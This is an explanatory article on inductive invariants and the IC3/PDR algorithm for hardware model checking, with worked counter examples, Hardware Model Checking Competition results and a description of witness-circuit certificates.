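# Inductive invariants at scale in hardware model checking and verified operating-system kernels

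## What is an inductive invariant, and how can one check cover an enormous number of states?

An inductive invariant is a statement about a system that is true when the system starts and that every step of the system preserves. It therefore stays true for as long as the system runs, and proving this doesn't require following individual runs. Chip designers use inductive invariants to show that a circuit can never enter a forbidden configuration, and the correctness proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel, also relies on them. In both cases, there are far more possible configurations than any computer could visit one at a time.

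Course slides from Harvey Mudd College trace the idea to a three-page paper of 1949, in which Alan Turing proposed that a programmer "make a number of definite assertions which can be checked individually". In 1967 Robert Floyd, in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached a proposition to each connection in a program's flow of control. He required that, for every command, if the proposition on the way in is true, the one on the way out is true as well. If the proposition at the program's entry is true, it follows by induction on the number of commands executed that each proposition is true whenever execution reaches it. According to *State Machines* (2015), a textbook chapter on MIT OpenCourseWare, Floyd's colleague Albert Meyer privately wondered how someone so brilliant could be excited by so trivial an observation, and it took a whole series of examples to change his mind.

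### States, steps and properties

A chip might contain a counter made of 64 one-bit registers, which together hold a whole number from 0 to 2^64 − 1. The counter starts at 0 and adds 2 on every clock tick, wrapping from 2^64 − 2 back to 0. The designer wants a guarantee that it never holds the value 7.

Each register is a state variable, and a state assigns a value to every state variable. With n bits there are 2^n possible states, or about 1.8 × 10^19 for the 64-bit counter. The formula Init is true of the states in which a run can begin. The counter has one such state, with all 64 bits at 0. The transition relation T is a formula over two copies of the state variables, one for the current state and one, marked with primes, for the next. It is true exactly when the second state can follow the first in one step. For the counter, T is x′ = x + 2, written out bit by bit. A state is reachable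 if some run from an initial state arrives at it. The counter reaches all 2^63 even numbers before it returns to 0.

A safety property is a statement that no reachable state is bad, such as "x is never 7". In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Leslie Lamport (2024) contrasts safety, which concerns what a program is allowed to do, with liveness, which concerns what it must eventually do. "The counter eventually reaches 8" is a liveness property and needs a further kind of argument. Safety also covers rules about several states, because extra variables can turn any safety property into a statement about single states. For example, the rule "the counter never holds the same value on two consecutive ticks" concerns pairs of states, but it becomes a statement about one state if a second register stores the previous value.

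### The three conditions

Write P for the safety property and Inv for a candidate invariant. Fan, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-IC3*, give the conditions under which Inv proves P in their usual form:

1. Init ⇒ Inv. Every initial state satisfies Inv.
2. Inv ∧ T ⇒ Inv′. If a state satisfies Inv, so does every state that can follow it in one step.
3. Inv ⇒ P. No state that satisfies Inv is bad.

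Suppose all three conditions hold. The system starts in an initial state, which satisfies Inv by condition 1. If every state reachable in n steps satisfies Inv, then by condition 2 so does every state reachable in n + 1 steps, because each one directly follows a state reachable in n steps. By induction, every reachable state satisfies Inv, and therefore P by condition 3. Each condition concerns only a single state or a pair of consecutive states, so a check that covers one step proves P for runs of any length.

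Condition 2 applies to every state that satisfies Inv, including, as Lamport stresses, states that no execution can reach. The person or program doing the check therefore doesn't need to know which states are reachable, which is often too hard to work out.

### A true property that is not inductive

One candidate for Inv is the property itself, "x ≠ 7". Condition 1 holds because the counter starts at 0, and condition 3 holds trivially. Condition 2 fails because the state x = 5 satisfies the candidate, but one step later the counter holds 7.

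The state x = 5 is a counterexample to induction because it satisfies the candidate but has a next state that does not. It is not a counterexample to the property, since the counter never holds 5. Su, Bu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CIII* that when a property is true, all its counterexamples to induction must be unreachable, because otherwise a run could pass through one of them into a bad state. The one-step check cannot distinguish reachable counterexamples from unreachable ones, because it assumes only that the current state satisfies the candidate, not that the system can reach it.

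Some authors call a statement "invariant" when it is true of all reachable states, and others when every step preserves it. MIT OpenCourseWare uses "preserved invariant" for the second meaning. The statement "x ≠ 7" is an invariant only in the first sense.

The remedy is to strengthen P. *k-Step Relative Inductive Generalization* (2010) defines a strengthening of P as a further formula F such that F and P together are inductive. Excluding counterexamples one at a time would take 2^63 separate facts. After we add "x ≠ 5" to rule out the offending state, 3 is a counterexample because it steps to 5. Adding "x ≠ 3" exposes 1, and adding "x ≠ 1" exposes 2^64 − 1, which wraps round to 1. The chain continues backwards through all the odd numbers.

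The statement "the lowest bit is 0" is an inductive invariant that proves the counter never reaches 7. The counter starts at 0, whose lowest bit is 0, and adding 2 does not change the lowest bit. Since 7 is 111 in binary, no state whose lowest bit is 0 can be 7. The statement is a single literal (one state variable or its negation), and it describes 2^63 states. No other set of states would work for this counter. Any inductive invariant must include every even number, since the counter reaches them all, and exclude every odd number, since repeatedly adding 2 to any of them leads to 7. Most systems have more states that are never reached and cannot lead to a bad state, and many different invariants are possible.

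A variant of the method called k-induction assumes that P held in k consecutive states instead of one. This is enough to prove some properties with a small k, but proving P for the counter requires k = 2^63. The sequence 3, 5, 7 is a counterexample to the induction step at k = 2, and 1, 3, 5, 7 is one at k = 3.

Some facts are also inductive only in combination. In *Understanding IC3*, Aaron Bradley considers a program that starts with x = 1 and y = 1 and at each step replaces both numbers by their sum. The aim is to prove y ≥ 1, which is not inductive alone because from x = −1 and y = 1 the next y is 0. The fact x ≥ 0 excludes this state, but it is not inductive alone either, because a negative y can make x negative. Together the two facts are inductive, since a number that is at least 0 plus a number that is at least 1 is at least 1. Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli, whose textbook Bradley quotes,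 strongly recommended proving small facts one after another where possible, but in this program neither fact can be proved first.

### Listing states and describing them

A program that visited the counter's reachable states one by one, at a billion per second, would need about 290 years. The check of condition 2 avoids this by working on a formula, whose length has little to do with the number of states that satisfy it. Adding a 65th bit to the counter doubles the number of even values, but the formula "the lowest bit is 0" stays the same length.

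Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, made this the basis of a verification method. Earlier tools had stored states in a list or table that grew with the number of states. The new method represented sets of states by formulas, stored as binary decision diagrams, which are a compact graph form of Boolean formulas. It handled models with more than 10^20 states. Burch and colleagues' explanation was that systems with many components often have "a regular structure", which makes the state space much less complex than its size would suggest. They added that the diagrams do not always prevent a state explosion.

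There are 2^(2^64) different sets of 64-bit states, far more than there are short formulas, so nearly all of these sets have no description much shorter than a list. The set of even numbers is a rare exception.

The language in which an invariant is written also matters. Su and colleagues give a small circuit that adds the same three inputs in two ways, storing intermediate values in registers r1 to r4 and the final sums in d1 and d2. The property d1 = d2 is true but not inductive, and adding the fact r1 + r2 = r3 + r4 makes it inductive. In a language with addition, that fact takes one line. Many model checkers, however, write their invariants as clauses over single bits (a clause is a list of literals, at least one of which must be true). In that form, the number of clauses grows exponentially with the width of the registers, because the clauses must encode every carry.

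### What a SAT solver does and what a proof assistant does

To test condition 2, a program asks whether it can fail: is there a state that satisfies Inv and has a next state that does not? In symbols, can anything make Inv ∧ T ∧ ¬Inv′ true? A SAT solver is a program that decides questions of this sort, whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a Boolean formula true. For the counter the query demands that the lowest bit be 0 now and 1 after the step, while the transition relation makes the two equal. Those demands contradict each other, and the solver can stop there. The other 63 bits play no part. One query about one step has covered all 2^63 states that satisfy the invariant. (Conditions 1 and 3 take a query each, about single states and equally short.)

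If the candidate had been "x ≠ 7", the solver would have returned the assignment x = 5, which anyone can check by hand. A "no" answer, meaning that no satisfying assignment exists, is harder to trust because it has no such obvious witness. *Pragmatics of Formally Verified Yet Efficient Static Analysis* (2024) notes that, for this reason, the SAT competition has since 2013 required certificates of unsatisfiability in its tracks for unsatisfiable formulas.

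A proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL or Coq, uses a fixed set of logical rules to check each step of a proof that people or software have written. The author of the proof still does most of the work, but the result can be more general. The SAT query above covers only a 64-bit counter, and a 65-bit counter needs a new query, whereas a proof assistant can check one proof that the lowest bit stays 0 in counters of every width. Kernel code needs general proofs like this because its lists and trees have no fixed size. The two kinds of tool can also be used together. A Coq extension called SMTCoq passes goals to outside solvers and uses a verified checker to process the certificates they produce, so the solvers themselves don't have to be trusted.

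### Checking an invariant and finding one

Checking "the lowest bit is 0" against the three conditions is routine, but the conditions don't help anyone find that invariant. *Plain and Simple Inductive Invariant Inference for Distributed Protocols in TLA+*, a 2022 paper on automating the search, identifies this step as the hard part. *Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants* (2020) observes that for most interesting classes of system, no algorithm can decide in every case whether an inductive invariant exists. A circuit has finitely many states, so a search must end eventually, but it may take too long to be practical.

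Each counterexample to induction helps the search for an invariant because it is a state that the invariant must exclude if the property is true. IC3, the algorithm behind many hardware model checkers, turns such states into pieces of an invariant automatically. The hard part is generalizing from "not 5" to "no odd number", which requires knowing why 5 never occurs. Lamport argues that a program's next action depends only on its current state, so if it does the right thing, that is because the current state satisfies an inductive invariant. In *Teaching Concurrency* (2016), he wrote that anyone who does not know the invariant does not completely understand why the algorithm works.

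Because finding and checking an invariant are separate tasks, separate programs can do them, and only the checker needs to be trustworthy. In 2024, the Hardware Model Checking Competition, an international contest between model checkers, began requiring any tool that reports a property as true to submit a certificate, which is essentially an inductive invariant. The rules assign the check to a separate tool, Certifaiger. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the certificates were compact and that checking them added minimal overhead. In *IC3-Evolve* (2026), a language model rewrites the search heuristics of a model checker. This is tolerable because the system rejects any new version that produces an invalid proof, however fast that version is.

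Checking can still take a long time. Froleyks, Yu and Biere (2025) selected certificate checks from the 2024 competition for a set of SAT benchmarks. The model checker rIC3 finished one design in 823 seconds, but the SAT solver MiniSat ran for more than ten hours on a single check of the resulting certificate. Although these are selected cases and MiniSat is an old solver, a query about one step can still be hard.

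Two claims about guarantees of this kind build on these definitions. The first is that structure, rather than the number of state variables, limits what people can prove. Structure here means the regularities of a system and its property that allow a short inductive invariant which someone can find and check. On this view, people may be able to prove a property of a design with a million registers but not of one with a few hundred. The second claim is that the environments in which AI agents act, such as file systems, networks and software tools, have structure comparable to that of chips and kernels. If both claims were true, the size of an agent's environment alone would not prevent people from proving that certain things can never happen there.

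## How does IC3 find an invariant by itself?

IC3 builds an inductive invariant out of many small lemmas, each of which excludes a state that blocks the proof, along with many similar states. Aaron Bradley published the algorithm in 2010, and its name stands for "Incremental Construction of Inductive Clauses for Indubitable Correctness". Earlier programs could already prove properties of circuits automatically, and most of IC3's design is a response to where they got stuck.

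### Where the earlier methods stop

The decision-diagram method of Burch, Clarke and their colleagues computes the reachable states exactly. It starts with the initial states and repeatedly adds their successors until a round adds no new states. The final set is the system's smallest inductive invariant. On the 64-bit counter, each round adds one even number, so the procedure needs 2^63 rounds, even though the diagram for the final set is tiny. On other designs, the diagrams can grow exponentially. The survey *Bounded Model Checking* identifies this growth as the main bottleneck, because memory then limits the size of circuit the method can handle.

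Bounded model checking, which dates from 1999, replaces the diagrams with a SAT solver. It writes out k copies of the transition relation end to end, which is known as unrolling, and asks whether any run of k steps begins in an initial state and ends in a bad one:

Init(x₀) ∧ T(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬P(xₖ)

A satisfying assignment gives a run that leads to a bug. An unsatisfiable result rules out bugs only in runs of that length. Proving the property this way requires increasing k until runs of at most k steps cover every reachable state, which for the counter means k = 2^63 − 1. k-induction also unrolls the transition relation and does no better on this counter.

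Ken McMillan's interpolation method of 2003 needs shorter unrollings because it generalises. It takes an unrolled query that has no solution and splits it after the first step. From the solver's proof it extracts an interpolant, a formula that is true of every state reachable in that first step and false of every state from which the remaining steps lead to a bad state. The interpolant usually describes a larger and simpler set than the exact one. The interpolant then replaces the initial states, and the procedure repeats until the sets stop growing. If a set grows large enough to include a state on the way to a bad one, the method starts over, typically with a longer unrolling. Somenzi and Bradley write in *IC3* that bounded model checking, k-induction and interpolation all fail when there are too many copies of T for the SAT solver.

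Bradley wanted an algorithm closer to the way people write such proofs, one easy lemma after another. With Zohar Manna he first built a checker that took a counterexample to induction and searched for a clause that excluded it and was inductive given the property and the lemmas found so far. Often no such clause exists. Somenzi and Bradley describe a system with two bits in which 00 steps only to itself, 01 can step to 10, and 10 steps to the bad state 11, so 10 is the counterexample to induction. The lemma "the first bit is 0" excludes 10 but doesn't hold after the step from 01 to 10. The lemma "the second bit is 1" also excludes 10 but is false in the initial state 00. The checker then had to set aside the single state 10, and on a large design this means listing states one at a time.

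### Frames

IC3 only requires a lemma to hold for a stated number of steps from the start, not forever. In the two-bit system, for example, IC3 can record that "the first bit is 0" holds for at least one step.

The records are a list of formulas F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, called frames. Frame Fᵢ describes a set that contains every state reachable in at most i steps, and normally contains unreachable states as well. Bradley (2011), in *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling*, keeps four conditions true throughout the run:

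1. F₀ is Init.
2. Fᵢ ⇒ Fᵢ₊₁. Each frame allows at least the states that the frame before it allows.
3. Fᵢ ∧ T ⇒ Fᵢ₊₁′. One step from a state in Fᵢ always ends in Fᵢ₊₁.
4. Fᵢ ⇒ P. No frame contains a bad state.

Een, Mishchenko and Brayton simplified Bradley's procedure and named it PDR in *Efficient Implementation of Property Directed Reachability*, the second widely used account of the algorithm. They drop condition 4 for the newest frame, which begins with no lemmas and so contains every state. This removes the special check that Bradley's program makes for bugs of length 0 and 1. The rest of this section follows their version.

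Every frame after F₀ is a list of clauses. IC3 enforces condition 2 by including every clause of Fᵢ₊₁ in Fᵢ, so later frames can have fewer clauses and allow more states.

### Blocking a state

In its main loop, IC3 uses the solver to check whether the newest frame contains a bad state. If it does, the solver returns one, and IC3 creates a proof obligation (s, i), which means it must show that s is unreachable within i steps. Here s is a cube, a conjunction of literals such as "top bit 1 and middle bit 1 and lowest bit 1". The negation of a cube is a clause, so IC3 excludes a cube by adding that clause.

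To discharge the obligation, IC3 confirms that s contains no initial state and then sends the solver one query:

Fᵢ₋₁ ∧ ¬s ∧ T ∧ s′

The query checks whether any state that is in the previous frame, Fᵢ₋₁, and outside s can step into s. If none can, the clause ¬s is inductive relative to Fᵢ₋₁, and IC3 may add it to every frame from F₁ to Fᵢ. To see why, suppose that a run did enter s within i steps, and consider its state just before it first did so. That state was outside s and was reached in at most i − 1 steps, so it was in Fᵢ₋₁. But the query has shown that no such state can step into s.

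Bradley added the term ¬s to the query, which makes the answer "no" more likely because it removes some of the possible starting states. In benchmark tests by Een and colleagues, PDR solved 723 problems with the term and 704 without it, and interpolation solved 656.

If the answer is "yes", the solver returns a state m in the previous frame that can step into s. IC3 cannot exclude s from Fᵢ until it has excluded m from Fᵢ₋₁, so it creates the obligation (m, i − 1) and handles it before returning to s. The search can move back through several frames, learning lemmas as it goes. IC3 always takes the obligation with the lowest frame number next. Bradley shows that this order matters when two states can each step to the other, because a different choice could create the same obligation again and again. If the chain reaches an initial state, its obligations form a real run to a bad state, and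 IC3 reports a bug. For a counter that starts at 0 and adds 2, with the false property "never 6", the chain would be 6, 4, 2, 0.

A predecessor returned by the solver assigns a value to every state variable, though most may be irrelevant to reaching s. PDR therefore sets one variable at a time to "unknown", simulates the circuit for one step, and discards the variable if the result still lies in s. With a limit of ten minutes per problem, PDR solved 38 of 274 hard industrial problems, compared with 11 without removing variables this way.

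### Generalising

Once the solver has confirmed that ¬s is inductive relative to the previous frame, IC3 generalises s by removing literals from it. Each removal doubles the number of states in the cube. IC3 keeps a removal if the larger cube still contains no initial state and the query above, with the larger cube in place of s, still has no solution. Otherwise it restores the literal. Some removals need almost no extra computation, because a SAT solver can report which literals it used to show that the query has no solution. In a handful of instrumented runs, blocking took about 80% of PDR's running time, and most of that was spent on generalisation.

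Finding the smallest possible cube is much harder than finding a small one, because removing one bit can fail on its own but succeed together with removing another. For example, suppose a 3-bit counter adds 2 at each step, the previous frame has no lemmas, and the cube is 111, the number 7. Removing the top bit gives {3, 7}, which fails because 1 steps to 3. Removing the middle bit gives {5, 7}, which fails because 3 steps to 5. Removing both gives all the odd numbers, which succeeds because no even number steps to an odd one. Bradley's program gives up after three failed attempts at such stronger removals. Een and colleagues tried the same technique in PDR and found no gain, solving 37 of the industrial problems with it and 38 without it.

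### Pushing lemmas forward and stopping

When the newest frame no longer contains a bad state, IC3 adds a new frame and tries to push lemmas into later frames. A clause c of Fᵢ moves into Fᵢ₊₁ if Fᵢ ∧ T ⇒ c′, meaning that every step from Fᵢ ends in a state that satisfies c. A lemma known to hold for i steps is then known to hold for i + 1.

IC3 can move lemmas forward together when they depend on one another. Consider a program with three integers x, y and z, all 1 at the start, which at each step replaces x by x + z, y by y + x and z by z + x. Proving the property y ≥ 1 requires x ≥ 0, which requires z ≥ 0, which in turn requires x ≥ 0, so neither lemma can be proved inductive before the other. If IC3 worked on integers, it could prove x ≥ 0 and z ≥ 0 separately for one step from the start and add both to F₁. A step from any state that satisfies the property and both lemmas preserves all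 three, so they move to F₂ together.

IC3 stops when two adjacent frames, Fᵢ and Fᵢ₊₁, have the same clauses. Condition 3 then becomes Fᵢ ∧ T ⇒ Fᵢ′, which makes Fᵢ inductive. Conditions 1 and 2 give Init ⇒ Fᵢ, and condition 4 gives Fᵢ ⇒ P, so Fᵢ is an inductive invariant that proves P. This argument does not depend on which literals the program dropped or in what order, so a bad choice can waste time but cannot produce a false proof.

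IC3 terminates on any finite system. Each new lemma removes at least one state from some frame, and a frame has finitely many states, so work on any fixed number of frames ends. The number of frames is also limited. Each frame contains all the states of the one before it, so if two neighbouring frames differ, the later one has at least one more state. With n state bits, this can happen at most 2^n times. Once two neighbours describe the same set of states, pushing copies every clause of the earlier one into the later one, and IC3 stops.

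The bound is useless for prediction, and Een and colleagues add that it does not explain why the algorithm performs well. Bradley lists 24 true properties that IC3 and at most two of its competitors had proved. IC3 needed 6 to 119 frames for them, and its proofs had 262 to 3,372 clauses.

### A 3-bit counter by hand

Let x be a 3-bit number that starts at 0 and increases by 2 at each step, wrapping round at 8. It cycles through 0, 2, 4 and 6. If it started at an odd number, it would cycle through 1, 3, 5 and 7. The property to prove is that x is never 7, and the cube for 7 is 111.

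F₀ contains only 0, so it has no bad state. IC3 opens F₁, which has no lemmas yet and therefore contains the bad state 7. Since 0 steps to 2, the solver confirms that 7 is unreachable in one step, and IC3 then generalises.

Suppose IC3 tries dropping the top bit first. The cube becomes {3, 7}, which doesn't contain 0 and can't be reached from 0 in one step, so IC3 drops the bit. Dropping the middle bit as well gives {1, 3, 5, 7}, which contains neither 0 nor its successor, 2, so IC3 drops that bit too. The last bit has to stay, since a cube with no literals contains every state, including 0. The remaining cube is "the lowest bit is 1", so the lemma is its negation, "the lowest bit is 0".

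F₁ now contains 0, 2, 4 and 6. It has no bad state, so IC3 creates F₂ and tries to push the lemma into it. Adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, so the lemma also holds in F₂. F₁ and F₂ are now equal, which completes the proof after seven queries. For the 64-bit counter, dropping literals in the same order removes 63 of them and takes 68 queries, each of which concerns a single step.

Suppose instead that IC3 tries the lowest bit first. Dropping it gives the cube {6, 7}, which 0 does not step into. Dropping the middle bit as well gives {4, 5, 6, 7}, which 0 does not step into either. The top bit has to stay, so the lemma is "the top bit is 0", or x < 4. This lemma holds after one step, when x is 0 or 2, but fails after two steps, when x is 4.

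F₁ now contains 0 to 3, with no bad state, and IC3 adds F₂. It cannot move the lemma x < 4 to F₂, because 2 is in F₁ and steps to 4, so F₂ still contains 7. Only 5 steps to 7, and 5 is not in F₁, so IC3 can exclude 7 from F₂ with the weaker lemma x < 6. It cannot move that lemma to F₃, because 4 is in F₂ and steps to 6, and it still cannot move x < 4 to F₂.

F₃ again contains 7, and its predecessor 5 is now in F₂. The predecessor of 5 is 3, which is in F₁, and the predecessor of 3 is 1, which is not in F₀. IC3 therefore holds the obligations (7, 3), (5, 2) and (3, 1), and it handles 3 first. The table lists every generalisation in this run, in which IC3 always tries the bits from lowest to highest.

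| State and frame | States in the frame before | Remove lowest bit? | Remove middle bit? | Remove top bit? | Lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 in F₁ | 0 | yes | yes | no, cube would contain 0 | x < 4 |
| 7 in F₂ | 0, 1, 2, 3 | yes | no, 2 steps to 4 | no, 0 steps to 2 | x < 6 |
| 3 in F₁ | 0 | no, 0 steps to 2 | yes | yes | lowest bit is 0 |
| 5 in F₂ | 0, 2 | no, 2 steps to 4 | yes | yes | lowest bit is 0 |
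| 7 in F₃ | 0, 2, 4 | no, 4 steps to 6 | yes | yes | lowest bit is 0 |

In the third row, IC3 finds the lemma that completes the proof. The cube for 3 is 011. Dropping its lowest bit would give {2, 3}, and the counter reaches 2, so IC3 keeps that bit and drops the other two. This gives the lemma "the lowest bit is 0". IC3 adds it to F₃, opens F₄ and pushes the lemma there. The older lemmas x < 4 and x < 6 stay in F₁ and F₂, so F₃ and F₄ are equal, and the proof ends after 34 queries, with the same invariant as before.

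IC3 can try the three bits in six orders. The three orders in which it tries the top bit before the lowest give the good lemma at once, and the other three give x < 4.

### How much does the order matter?

*A-IC3* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways generalisation can go wrong. Removing too many literals gives a lemma, such as x < 4, that excludes many states but is false a few steps later, so IC3 can't push it forward. Removing too few gives a lemma that excludes only a handful of states, so IC3 then has to deal with many similar ones.

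The evidence on order is mixed. Bradley reports poor results from any arbitrary fixed order. His program prefers to keep literals that occur often among the states it is currently trying to exclude, though he says that none of the rules he tried was particularly effective. Een and colleagues tested this rule against its reverse and against a fixed order, and saw no difference in the number of problems solved. These were totals over a large benchmark set, where gains on some designs can cancel losses on others. The result is therefore stronger evidence against that rule than against the importance of order, since the counter takes 7 queries or 34 depending on the order.

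More recent checkers instead work on the removals that fail. When a removal fails, the solver returns a state that caused the failure, and the checker can try to exclude that state too and then attempt the removal again. *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that also tries to exclude that state's predecessors, and their predecessors in turn. This takes more queries, so the program does it only for states that several attempts have already failed to exclude.

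### Lemmas about bits and lemmas about words

In both original versions every lemma is a clause over single bits. Some simple facts then need many lemmas. Fan and colleagues give the case of two n-bit registers u and v that always hold the same value. A checker that can write lemmas about whole registers, known as word-level lemmas, needs only one, u = v. A bit-level checker needs 2n clauses, two for each position j:

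(¬uⱼ ∨ vⱼ) and (uⱼ ∨ ¬vⱼ)

The left clause forbids u from having a 1 where v has a 0, and the right clause forbids the reverse. For 64-bit registers that makes 128 clauses, and IC3 must find each one through a generalisation that could go wrong.

Fan and colleagues give an example of a lemma that holds at first and fails later. Their design has two copies of a controller, which must finish at the same moment. Each copy is idle (state 00), working (10) or done (11). Searching back from a violation, IC3 finds a case where the first copy is done and the second is still working. To exclude it, a standard bit-level checker removes literals until it has the lemma "the lowest bit of the first copy's state is 0". This is true one step after the start, when neither copy can be done yet, but false later. If the checker had also kept the literal for the lowest bit of the second copy's state, it would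 have had one of the four clauses that make up "both copies are in the same state". That equality continues to hold, and in their system a language model proposed it as a lemma after reading the design.

Arithmetic is harder for IC3, as the previous section's circuit with two ways of adding showed. Su and colleagues identify arithmetic as a weakness of rIC3, which translates designs into single bits before it starts.

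One remedy is to let bit-level lemmas use internal signals, the intermediate values that a circuit computes between its registers. A fact that takes many clauses over registers may take few over these signals, but every problem then has more variables. rIC3 solved 564 of 840 benchmark designs with this option and 606 without it, though the 564 included 12 that no other configuration in the comparison solved.

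The other remedy is to run the algorithm on words, as Welp and Kuehlmann did when they extended PDR to formulas about bit-vectors. Generalisation then becomes the difficult part. It is obvious what can be removed from a cube of bits, but a word-level checker has to choose among equalities, comparisons and sums, and there are far more of those. Een and colleagues saw the same tension in the original algorithm, which generalises efficiently because it can learn only clauses over state variables. For word-level checkers, Bradley advised using families of lemmas so simple that they would be useless in any other algorithm, and relying on IC3 to combine them.

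## How well does automatic invariant search work on hardware designs?

The Hardware Model Checking Competition, which runs model checkers on the same problems under the same limits, is the main public test of programs that search for invariants in circuits. In the 2025 edition rIC3, the strongest entry, solved 274 of 330 bit-level safety problems. It proved the property in 175 of them and found a run that violates it in the other 99. These figures cover only the competition's problems. In the largest industrial projects that Intel and Arm have published, engineers either wrote the difficult invariants themselves or settled for checks of limited depth.

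### The 2025 competition

*Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) gives the competition's rules and results. Each problem is one circuit with one property. Each model checker had one hour of wall-clock time per problem, on its own machine with 16 processor cores and a 120 GB memory limit.

The organisers started from 20,532 word-level problems that people had submitted over several years. They removed the 5,412 that every 2025 participant had solved within ten seconds. They sorted the rest into 12 families by submitter and year, then randomly drew at most 35 bit-vector and 60 array problems from each family. A bit-vector problem has only fixed-width registers, while an array problem also has memories, which a word-level tool can treat as whole tables. The draw gave 330 bit-vector and 310 array problems. The organisers also translated the bit-vector problems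 to bit level, so these appeared in two tracks. A fourth track reused 264 liveness problems from 2017.

| Track | Problems | Best model checker | Solved | Property proved | Violation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-level safety | 330 | rIC3 | 274 | 175 | 99 |
| Bit-level liveness | 264 | nuXmv | 220 | 113 | 107 |
| Word-level, bit-vectors | 330 | rIC3 | 267 | 170 | 97 |
| Word-level, arrays | 310 | Pono | 165 | 110 | 55 |

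The model checkers together left 86 of the 594 bit-level problems and 171 of the 640 word-level problems unsolved. The two liveness entries together solved 224 of their 264 problems, so about 46 of the 86 must be safety problems, or 14% of the safety track. Most of the unsolved word-level problems involve memories. In the bit-vector track, rIC3 solved 267 problems and other checkers solved at least 8 more, leaving at most 55 unsolved, so at least 116 of the 171 must come from the array track.

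Su and colleagues say that translating memories into bits can make a problem explode in size, which is why rIC3 doesn't handle them. A memory of 1,024 32-bit words, for example, adds 32,768 state variables to a design. But size doesn't seem to be the only obstacle, because Pono and AVR can reason about a memory without translating it into bits, and they also did poorly. A likely reason is that proofs about memories often need a lemma about every cell at once, which is harder to guess than a clause over a few registers.

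In the bit-vector track, rIC3, which works on single bits, solved 267 problems, while AVR and Pono, which reason about whole registers, solved 233 and 212. Word-level lemmas can be far shorter than bit-level ones, and AVR solved six problems that no other entry in the track could. Word-level reasoning therefore helps on some designs, but nobody has yet made it the better choice on average.

### What the scores imply about chips

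A score of 83% on this collection doesn't mean that a model checker can settle 83% of the properties of a typical chip. The collection leaves out easy problems, which lowers the score. But this filter removes fewer problems than one might expect, because a problem stays in the pool if even one weak entry takes eleven seconds to solve it.

The origin of the problems matters more. In 2025 Po-Chun Chien of LMU Munich submitted 8,459 properties, about two-fifths of the pool. *From Programs to Circuits* (2026), by SoSy-Lab, a research group at the same university, is about translating C programs into circuits so that hardware model checkers can verify software. Preiner and colleagues don't break the submission down by origin, but some of these hardware problems may well have begun as programs. According to Froleyks and colleagues, the 2024 collection included software problems as well as properties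 of open-source processor cores, branch-coverage questions, and checks that two versions of a circuit behave identically.

The cap per family stops any one submitter from dominating the draw, but it also makes a family's weight in the score unrelated to how common such designs are in industry. The competition collects publicly available problems, so it excludes designs that companies keep secret.

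A chip also has thousands of properties, and a design team wants nearly all of them settled, so the success rate per property is a poor guide to how often the tools can handle a whole design. On the other hand, an engineer who gets no answer after an hour can simplify the circuit, supply a lemma or let the program run overnight, and the competition allows none of these. The results show that fully automatic tools can prove many nontrivial properties, and that there are some properties none of the tools can settle within an hour.

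The 2025 edition appears to be the latest. The proceedings of the host conference's 2026 meeting (Dutertre and Könighofer, 2026) contain no report of another.

### How fast are the tools improving?

ABC, a model checker from Berkeley, dominated the bit-level track from 2008 until certificates became compulsory. Su and colleagues compared its PDR engine with rIC3 on 840 problems from the 2019, 2020 and 2024 competitions. Each program ran on a single thread for up to an hour per problem. rIC3 solved 606, ABC 516, and Bradley's reference implementation of IC3 486.

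Part of rIC3's lead comes from a SAT solver that its developers wrote for IC3. rIC3 solved 564 problems when they replaced this solver with the general-purpose MiniSat. IC3 makes many small queries, most of which take milliseconds. A query about a lemma depends mainly on the logic that feeds the registers in that lemma, so the special solver leaves the other variables unassigned. The number of registers in the whole design therefore affects each query less than one might expect. rIC3 solved a further 16 problems by spending more effort on generalisation only when a state is hard to exclude.

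No single method is best on every problem. Avy, which combines IC3 with interpolation, solved 488 of the 840 problems, including 29 that no other program in the comparison solved. AVR solved only 353, but these included 22 that no other program solved. Competition entries therefore usually run several methods in parallel. The competition version of rIC3 uses 16 threads: 11 for variants of IC3, four for bounded model checking and one for k-induction. It solved 245 of the 319 bit-level problems of 2024, and the corresponding version of ABC solved 226.

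Solvers have improved modestly over several years. In 2025 the competition organisers ran the 2020 version of ABC outside the ranking, and it solved 255 problems, 19 fewer than rIC3. Faster machines help even less. rIC3 solved 248 of the 2024 problems on the competition's 4.5 GHz processors, and 243 when Froleyks and colleagues ran it on the older 2020 cluster with the same number of cores at 2.1 GHz. Since roughly doubling the clock speed added only five problems, most of the unsolved ones are probably well out of reach.

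### Witness circuits

The certificate that the competition requires for each bit-level safety proof takes the form of a second circuit, the witness circuit, which has its own registers, starting values, update logic and property. It usually shares some or all of its registers with the original. Certifaiger, the competition's certificate checker, turns the comparison into five SAT queries. Leaving aside constraints, which are extra assumptions that a problem may place on its states, they establish the following:

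1. Reset: if the shared registers have their starting values in the original, they have valid starting values in the witness.
2. Transition: if the shared registers take a legal step in the original, that step is legal in the witness.
3. Property: any state that satisfies the witness's property satisfies the original property.
4. Base: every starting state of the witness satisfies the witness's property.
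5. Step: every step of the witness from a state that satisfies its property ends in another such state.

The base and step checks show that the witness's property is an inductive invariant of the witness circuit. The reset and transition checks ensure that every run of the original has a matching run in the witness. If the original could reach a bad state, the matching run would reach a state that violates the witness's property, which the base and step checks rule out. Certifaiger also checks that the witness's starting values don't depend on one another in a circle, since the matching run might otherwise have no valid first state.

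In the simplest case, the witness is the original circuit with its property replaced by the invariant. The reset and transition checks are then trivial, and the other three are the usual conditions for a proof by induction. A witness can also be smaller than the original. For the 64-bit counter that adds 2 and must never hold 7, the witness needs only one register, which matches the counter's lowest bit. The register starts at 0 and keeps its value at every step, and the witness's property is that the register is 0. Other witnesses may need extra registers. For example, a tool that proves a property by k-induction can add registers that record the last few states, so that one step of the witness carries the information of several steps of the original.

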